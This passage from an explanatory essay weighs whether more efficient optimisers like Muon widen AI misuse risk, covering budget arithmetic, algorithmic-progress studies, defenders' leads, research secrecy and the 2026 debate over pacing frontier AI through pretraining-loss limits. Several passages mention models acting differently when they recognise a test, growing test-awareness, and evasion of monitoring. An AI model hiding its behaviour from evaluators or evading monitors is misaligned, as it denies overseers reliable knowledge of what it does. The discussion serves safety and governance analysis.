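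This argument is fairly convincing about deterrence by states, but much defence does not rely on deterrence. A software company that uses a model to find its own vulnerabilities makes attacks fail without identifying or punishing anyone, and a small company may well be short of compute. Chan and colleagues accept that better defences could reduce total harm even if the number of attacks rises, and they say the balance is still uncertain.

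Fine-tuning still matters because pretraining is unlikely to become cheap for everyone soon. If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every nine months, it takes about 12 years to fall to $1,000. A single optimiser that doubles efficiency would shorten that by nine months. This would not bring a frontier model within an individual's budget, but it could matter a great deal to a group that was already close to affording one.

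### An example with budgets

How many developers are close to affording dangerous capability depends on how budgets are distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of developers with a budget of at least B is proportional to B^(−a). The higher a is, the rarer large budgets are relative to small ones. If a = 1, ten times as many developers can afford a $1 million run as a $10 million run. If a = 1.5, about 32 times as many can.

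Let C be the cost of training a model with some dangerous capability. An improvement that divides this cost by k multiplies the number of developers who can afford it by

(C/k)^(−a) / C^(−a) = k^a

The table shows what happens when k = 2 and benign developers have an exponent of 1.

| Exponent for malicious developers | Growth in benign developers | Growth in malicious developers | Change in ratio of malicious to benign |
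|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.41 times | −29% |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | none |
| 1.5 | 2 times | 2.83 times | +41% |

If 1,000 benign and 10 malicious developers could afford the capability before, the last row gives 2,000 and about 28 afterwards. If the cost fell a hundredfold, the same exponents would give 100 times as many benign developers and 1,000 times as many malicious ones, raising the ratio of malicious to benign developers tenfold. The same optimiser can therefore raise or lower the malicious share, depending on how each group's budgets are distributed, which is independent of the algorithm.

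There is some evidence about the exponent for developers in general. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶. A fifteenfold drop in the number of models for a tenfold increase in compute implies an exponent of about 1.2. This estimate is rough because it counts models instead of developers and relies on only two models above the higher threshold.

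The exponent also changes over time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶, which implies an exponent of only 0.3. Halving the cost of training would then increase the number of models above the higher threshold by only about a quarter. If the forecast is right, a more efficient optimiser widens access most for capabilities near the frontier, which few developers can yet afford.

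There is no comparable count of malicious developers. Their exponent may be high if most of those who matter are criminal gangs or terrorist cells, which rarely have a technology company's budget, but it could be low if most are hostile states, which may have very large budgets. The power law may also not hold for the largest budgets, if even the richest malicious group has far less money than it needs.

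### Why a threshold makes absolute numbers matter

Suppose each malicious developer with the capability has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With ten such developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

With twenty malicious developers, the probability is 18.2%. The formula does not include the number of benign developers, so if that number has also doubled, the ratio of benign to malicious developers stays the same but the danger still nearly doubles. This is the argument for counting malicious developers, rather than using the ratio, whenever a capability is dangerous above some fixed level. For example, a pathogen is just as deadly when thousands of law-abiding laboratories have equally good models.

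Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes similar reasoning as common in some AI safety circles. On this view, advanced AI could make hugely harmful attacks much easier, and the world contains enough bad actors for that to be a serious problem. Toner is less convinced that stopping the technology from spreading is the answer. She prefers to use "adaptation buffers", which Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. This is very close to Heim and Pilz's critical period.

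The threshold argument is weaker when harm depends on the attacker's advantage over the defender. A fraudster whose messages must get past a bank's detection model gains little from a better model if the bank's model improves equally. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep their lead as efficiency improves. That would favour the defender here, as long as the leaders are benign and their models are available for defence.

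Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, are less confident about that lead. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every model with one who starts at the same level but multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Under their main assumptions, the gap in loss between the two developers' models peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute reduces loss by less. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years. They warn that individuals could eventually have access to dangerous capabilities such as bioweapon design. But they also say that a small difference in loss can decide a contest between adversaries, so the defender's advantage may last longer in such contests than the shrinking gap suggests.

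Harm also need not rise with the number of attackers if defences improve as fast as access spreads. If better defences cut each attacker's yearly chance of success from 1% to 0.5%, twenty attackers pose a yearly risk of 9.5%, almost the same as ten did before. Tucker and colleagues argued that the net effect of data efficiency on misuse depends on how far a field favours attack or defence, how widely people adopt the defences, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models.

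Defences seem more likely to keep up in software than in biology, because a company can find and fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The threshold argument is therefore most persuasive for biological weapons and much less persuasive for fraud.

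### Is money the obstacle?

The weakest premise of this view is that the price of training is the main thing holding malicious developers back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives it some support, observing that the first groups to replicate GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. This is evidence that developers need money, but those groups also had skilled engineers, so it doesn't show that money is enough.

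Compute is also only one of a developer's costs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists other costs of advanced models, including engineers' labour and repeated experiments. A malicious group must also pay for the rest of its attack and for avoiding the police. If compute makes up a tenth of its total costs, an optimiser that halves the compute bill reduces the total by 5%. In the example with budgets, k is then about 1.05 instead of 2, and with an exponent of 1.5 the number of malicious developers who can afford the attack rises by 8% instead of 183%. A legitimate company that spends most of its money on compute would save a much larger share of its total costs.

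Lack of skill may be a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others when training smaller models. Part of that gap comes from better data, but an inexperienced group could easily waste more compute than Muon would save. Chan and colleagues think that writing the code is a minor barrier to fine-tuning, thanks to tutorials and free software. Pretraining a large model is much harder. AI systems able to do AI research could eventually make up for a malicious group's lack of experts. Barnett warns that such systems would weaken any restriction that relies on tracking human researchers.

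A more efficient optimiser does not supply the data a developer needs to train a dangerous model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes attempts to keep models from learning dangerous skills by leaving harmful knowledge out of their training data. This appears to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This finding suggests that efficient training alone can't make up for missing data. The data is harder to get in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues note that some information about biological and chemical weapons is already public, but that practitioners may also have knowledge they never wrote down.

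A better optimiser reduces the number of chips a developer needs as well as the cost of training. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so a group with plenty of money might still struggle to get thousands of chips without attracting attention. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. An optimiser that doubled efficiency again would reduce that to about 500. A group that can afford chips but has to smuggle them may benefit more from having half as many to hide than from saving money.

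## The view that large, mostly law-abiding developers gain most

On one view, falling training costs are good news because a more efficient optimiser mostly benefits developers who already have a lot of compute. An improvement that lets a small group afford to train a model as good as last year's best also lets a large company train a better one. Most large companies are ordinary businesses that don't want to help anyone commit fraud or release a pathogen. On this view, they stay ahead of any malicious group and can use their lead to prepare for what it might do.

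### Why the biggest spenders might gain most

When training has become more efficient, AI companies have tended to use the savings to train stronger models (the performance effect). Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examined this after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Many commentators predicted that demand for chips would fall. Epoch argues, however, that spending on compute has risen more than a thousandfold over the deep-learning era, even though the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen rapidly, recently by a factor of about three each year.

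The two trends could coincide without one causing the other, since investors had other reasons to spend. But better algorithms could plausibly increase spending, because they raise the quality a company can expect from a large training run and so make the run a better investment. Epoch also describes how the rise in spending could end. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 as computing became vastly cheaper, then shrank as a share of the economy, perhaps because most customers had what they needed. If demand for AI levels off in the same way, an optimiser that halves the compute for a model will mostly just halve what a developer spends on training it. But Epoch expects spending to keep rising, because systems that can do more kinds of human work would open new markets.

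As long as large developers spend their savings on stronger models, they should usually be the first to find a new dangerous capability, and can use the critical period to build defences. Pilz and colleagues add that a large developer may keep an advantage in defence even when everyone's models are about equally good, because it has enough processors to run more copies of its model, or to run them faster. Toner suggests preparations that don't involve AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

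The view also relies on the claim that benign developers far outnumber malicious ones. This is very likely true of the people who train neural networks today, but the ratio alone doesn't determine total harm, which also depends on whether the benign majority does anything that protects others. For example, a company that uses Muon to train a better shopping assistant benefits from Muon without making any attack harder.

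Academic and safety researchers are more likely to help with defence, and many of them are short of compute. An optimiser that doubles efficiency lets a university group run about twice as many experiments on small models, but it does much less to make frontier-scale experiments possible. A group with 1/100,000 of the compute needed for a large developer's training run would, after the doubling, have the equivalent of 1/50,000.

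### Do better algorithms favour large developers?

So far, the argument only requires that large developers benefit along with everyone else. A stronger claim is that better algorithms help them more than others. The main evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues. They tried to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

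Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they reverted one component of a modern network to an older version and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. The network was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
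| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| A newer way of recording word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains together overstated the total improvement. When the team compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a common type of language model before 2017, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. The team likens the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

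They then added published estimates for three changes that were hard to test on small models, which brought the total to about 76, or about 1/290 of 22,000.

Their explanation is that some of the gains are scale-dependent. To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. The Transformer curve is the one from the first section, with an exponent of 0.093. The LSTM curve is flatter:

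LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. On the fitted curves, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at reaching 2.5.

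The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 put too much compute into the network. Researchers corrected it in 2022 with Chinchilla scaling. At large budgets, following the old rule wastes more compute as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using published formulas instead of measuring it.

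They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a gain of 352, the better division of compute 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360. Since the gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. (The figure of 22,000 is Ho and colleagues' estimate. The reconstruction falls short of it by a factor of 6.5, which the researchers think could come from better data or from many small innovations they did not test.)

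They conclude that larger developers have gained more from algorithmic progress. A developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have seen a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for chips over ten years. The gain at the frontier was in the thousands.

Large developers may also be better at finding such algorithms. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use. It seemed to offer little in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but it became important as models grew. A developer who can afford only small experiments could easily discard a method like that.

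### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments stop at compute budgets about five orders of magnitude below those they are meant to explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating", and points out that whether a gain depends on scale might depend on the scale at which it is measured. Gundlach and colleagues checked how sensitive the total gain is to the two exponents. Changing the difference between them by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every version, so that finding is more robust than the total.

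They also ran no experiments on training data, and Epoch argues that better data may explain much of the progress attributed to algorithms. They may have understated their case by counting mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates of the gain, sevenfold and twentyfold, and in both the gain grows with compute.

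### Optimisers look like an exception

It would be easy to conclude from all this that a better optimiser also helps large developers most. But the same researchers tested that separately, and the result was different. They trained Transformers with SGD across the range of sizes and found almost the same exponent as with AdamW. When two methods share an exponent α and differ only in the number A that multiplies C^(−α), the compute-equivalent gain is

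f = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

The proportional saving doesn't depend on C, so it is the same at every budget. On this evidence, a student and a frontier developer who switch from SGD to AdamW both get a gain of about 1.67. The finding that larger developers gain more comes mostly from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, and it doesn't apply to optimisers.

The evidence for this exception is thin because it comes from one pair of optimisers on very small models, and the runs with SGD were notably less stable. Muon may behave differently, although *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical exponents for Muon and AdamW, which agrees with the result for SGD. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits a curve on which Muon's advantage disappears by seven billion parameters, in which case smaller developers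 would gain most. If Muon did improve the exponent, however, its advantage would grow with every doubling of compute, as *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, and large developers would gain more.

### Equal savings can have unequal effects

Even if an optimiser saves every developer the same proportion of compute, they may not benefit equally, because the effect of compute depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a small developer has 10²⁰ FLOP, a large one has 10²², and a new optimiser doubles efficiency for both. The first row of the table uses the Transformer curve above. The other two rows use invented relationships: a test score that rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a maximum task length that grows with the square root of compute.

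| Measure | Small developer | Large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss (lower is better) | 1.19 → 1.12 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.41 → 0.39 |
| Test score | 50 → 53 | 70 → 73 | 20 → 20 |
| Longest task, in hours | 1 → 1.4 | 10 → 14.1 | 9 → 12.7 |

The small developer gains slightly more if performance is measured by loss, but the large one gains ten times as much if it is measured by task length. So whether large developers gain most from an optimiser depends on which measure is relevant to harm.

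### Cheap models may catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the comparison between a developer with a fixed $1,000 budget and one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, is about the first row. In it, Gundlach and colleagues calculate when the gap in loss between the two is largest:

t = ln[ln(g × i) / ln g] / (α × ln i)

Here g is the yearly growth in efficiency that both developers share (1.4 from chips times 2.8 from algorithms, or about 3.9), i is the 3.6-fold growth in the larger developer's spending, and α is 0.155. With these values, the gap starts to shrink after about 3.3 years.

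The formula does not include the developers' starting compute, so a single optimiser that doubled efficiency for both would not change the date of the peak. It would make the gap about 10% smaller throughout (2^(−0.155) is about 0.9). Steady improvement in optimisers would have a larger effect, because it would raise g and bring the peak forward.

The researchers call the period when large developers are well ahead a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn how powerful models behave and design safety procedures before such models are widespread. They even suggest that faster investment by a safe organisation could help by giving it more time for safety research. But they note that small groups could also accumulate power during that period.

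Their data on real models only partly fit the prediction. The best models at a given running cost had been catching up with the best models overall. But when the researchers used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training budget, the gap looked constant or even wider. The prediction also assumes that progress comes from learning to predict a fixed body of human text, but developers now train models in other ways too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason at length. This is a reason not to assume that the leaders are running out of ways to improve, though it doesn't show that the gap between large and small developers is widening.

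Members of the same MIT group have since narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that low-budget models eventually catch up on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. They and the leading models both approach the ceiling, so the gap shrinks towards zero. On a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap instead widens by the same amount every year. These results hold even if algorithms favour larger runs by improving the exponent, because this has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's compute.

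The same ability can often be measured either way. Suppose a task consists of n steps, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and its user wants the whole task to succeed with probability q. Then the longest task it can manage is about

n = −ln(q) / ε

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. A leading developer whose models are only slightly more accurate per step may therefore be far ahead in the length of tasks they can complete.

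The danger from some kinds of misuse has something like a ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, further improvement may add little to the danger, so the leaders' advantage only delays when others reach that level. Other abilities useful for misuse have no obvious ceiling, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly they can adapt to a defence. A developer with more compute may stay ahead in these indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence can depend on different abilities. A model that is better at finding flaws may not be better at repairing them, so a lead in general ability doesn't guarantee a lead in defence.

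### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Many Chinese companies are in this position. In 2025, the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

Greater efficiency narrows the gap between richer and poorer developers only if it helps the poorer ones more. If both adopt a published optimiser that improves efficiency by the same factor for each, a tenfold gap remains tenfold.

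Epoch considers three ways a poorer developer might do better. It could invent better methods than its rivals, but richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It could also copy others' work, as a small academic team did when it came close to reproducing the protein-prediction model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But richer companies can easily copy what others publish too. The most promising option is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch guesses, with little confidence, that this reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

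This supports the view that large developers will keep their lead for now, but it is less reassuring about misuse. Epoch considers who can compete across a broad range of abilities, whereas a malicious developer may need only one. Epoch thinks distillation can save far more compute for a developer who wants only a narrow ability, and in one case, on a mathematics test, it saved several orders of magnitude. A malicious group could therefore get everything it needed while the leaders stayed well ahead overall.

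### Large developers may not be benign

The view also assumes that large developers are benign, but having a lot of compute is no evidence of good intentions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would receive hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. She called this an "unbelievable amount of computing power" and described the country as an autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. An autocratic government could use strong models to monitor its critics without breaking any of its own laws, so a law-abiding developer isn't necessarily benign.

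If a hostile state is among the biggest spenders, a better optimiser helps it train stronger models, just as it helps a legitimate company. Algorithms that give larger gains at larger scale would help it even more than they help smaller benign developers. So the finding that larger developers gain more is reassuring only if one already trusts them.

Benign companies can also be careless, and theft can quickly end their lead. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of highly capable models.

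A lead also protects people only if somebody uses it. A company that discovers a dangerous capability still has to tell the people who could defend against it, and they have to act. Hospitals and power companies may take years to replace vulnerable software, even if a model finds the flaws quickly. Toner also warns that defenders may have very little time. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no lead.

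Competition doesn't obviously encourage companies to use their lead for defence. Customers pay for better products, while the benefits of work such as disease monitoring go to everyone. A more efficient optimiser makes that work cheaper, but a company's reason to do it would still have to come from regulation, public funding or its own principles.

The defender's-lead argument is also in some tension with the open publication of optimisers. Defenders lengthen their lead by keeping a method to themselves, but if everyone adopts it at once, they gain no extra time and their lead can shrink. Someone who wants trustworthy developers to stay ahead therefore has more reason to favour an optimiser that only those developers have than one, like Muon, that anybody can download. Frontier developers already publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of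 GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

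## The view that speeding up every developer is itself the danger

Some researchers think the main risk doesn't depend on whether developers have good or bad intentions. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable AI system does what its developer wants, so even a well-meaning company could build one it can't control. On this view, a better optimiser is dangerous because it speeds up every developer and leaves less time to learn how to prevent such an accident.

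### Two dates

The argument is that developers may train a system that could do enormous damage if it pursued goals they did not intend, before researchers learn how to give such a system the right goals, or at least how to notice and stop it when it has the wrong ones. That would put everyone in danger, whoever trained the system.

Well-meaning developers could lose this race because they don't write a model's goals into it directly. They train it until its outputs score well, and they can't tell from its billions of parameters why it produces those outputs. Testing helps, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

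A better optimiser brings the powerful system closer, by about six months if it doubles efficiency and compute keeps growing at its recent pace. This is true whether or not the developers are malicious. In the earlier example, only four of the 500 developers able to train a dangerous model were malicious, but someone who fears a loss of control worries about all 500, since any of them could make the mistake.

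### Organisations that kept methods to themselves

Anyone who holds this view has a reason not to publish a more efficient training method, even if no criminal would use it. At least three organisations have adopted policies along these lines.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. In 2023, it gave both competition and safety as reasons for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, because both lead a company to keep the same things secret.

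In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about uncontrollable AI, went further by keeping the results of its new research private by default. It would release a result only if it decided there was a good reason to. In late 2020 its leaders said that this research had largely failed, and MIRI later turned mainly to policy and public communication. It is hard to judge whether the secrecy slowed anybody down, since outsiders never saw the withheld results.

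Anthropic's policy applies most directly to optimisers. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company classed research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, which it said it generally didn't publish because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also trained a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

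Anthropic now trains some of the strongest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that it is racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. But Anthropic still withholds methods. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy has a drawback for people who want AI to slow down, because they also need the public to know how fast it is advancing.

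### The pacing debate of 2026

Withholding a method slows other developers but not the one that has it. In 2026, people inside the leading companies began to ask for limits on every developer. In July, over 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability.

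Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but he called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November. The five elements of his proposals were risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

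In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, with independent auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough by itself, and would use it to agree on something more durable.

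A cap of this kind might do little to stop work on optimisers. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats activities that need little compute as negligible. Inventing a better update rule on a few processors would hardly count towards the cap, although testing the rule on a large model would.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on a different quantity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. He calls this loss "log-perplexity". He acknowledged that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

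overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 corresponds to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

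*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the proposal. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also expects today's main methods of auditing models to get worse, and models to become more aware of when they are in a test or in training. If he is right, the first of the two dates is getting closer while the second is moving further away.

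### What a limit on loss covers that a limit on compute misses

Suppose developers agree to use at most 10²⁶ FLOP per training run. An optimiser that doubles efficiency then lets them train a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, without breaking the agreement. If efficiency triples each year, after two years they can train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. A limit on loss doesn't weaken in this way, because a developer whose optimiser is twice as efficient reaches the permitted loss with half the compute and then has to stop.

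Anthropic has given some evidence that this matters in practice. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the company's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶.

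A limit on loss would also change who benefits from a better optimiser. Developers already at the limit could not use it to lower their loss further, so they would not get the performance effect, at least in pretraining. Those with a higher loss could still use it to catch up. A rule meant to prevent a loss of control could therefore shorten the defenders' lead over malicious developers, particularly if researchers kept publishing better optimisers while the leaders waited.

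Developers who agree to any shared limit need to measure it the same way. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per piece. If one model splits a passage into 100 pieces with an average loss of 0.8, its total loss is 80. A model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 130 pieces has the same total loss but an average of 0.62. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment was easy. The developers would also have to test their models on the same text.

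### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming Pachocki's disclosure and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve goes back to the first Claude, in 2023, and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Anthropic's best released model. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, set out in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

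The loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers now follow pretraining with a long period of reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

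Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as useful. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and since minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues suspect there are subtler ones.

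The third drawback is that if companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already proposed related measures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

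These objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes "other measurements". He had also already listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty. For anyone concerned with optimisers, the more serious problem is that a limit on loss restricts the use of better methods but not their discovery. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the same problem, saying that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

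Larsen and colleagues call the unused methods an "overhang". A company could apply all of them at once when the limit ends or if it decides to break the limit. If efficiency had tripled during a year's wait, the company could immediately train a model that would have needed three times as much compute under the old methods. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit progress in pretraining algorithms as well, which could include optimisers. But they support Pachocki's limit even without this, because they think the benefit of the extra time probably outweighs the harm from faster progress afterwards.

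### What OpenAI's curve shows about optimisers

OpenAI's figures do show very rapid progress. In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines, meeting in February 2026, to the losses of 13 models. Before that month the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes one at the new rate. The step from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.7 then takes five or six months. Steady growth in compute wouldn't produce this acceleration by itself, because on an ordinary scaling curve each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less.

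OpenAI's chart does not show that optimisers caused the difference. A model's loss depends on compute, data and algorithms, and the chart does not separate their effects. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the same plot against training compute, which would at least control for compute.

There is also an ordinary explanation for the timing. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused compute took effect together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation to beat. It fits an observation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)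 that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. (The same article cites a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though its author doubts this.)

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two of the three causes, though only for small models. They trained models with different combinations of openly published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The optimiser is only one part of a recipe, which also includes the network's design, its starting parameters and the learning-rate schedule. If data mattered as much at OpenAI in 2026, optimisers would account for a small part of the acceleration. But 10¹⁹ FLOP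 is far below the scale of a frontier model, and the recipes and data tested all date from before the acceleration began.

### AI that improves its own training

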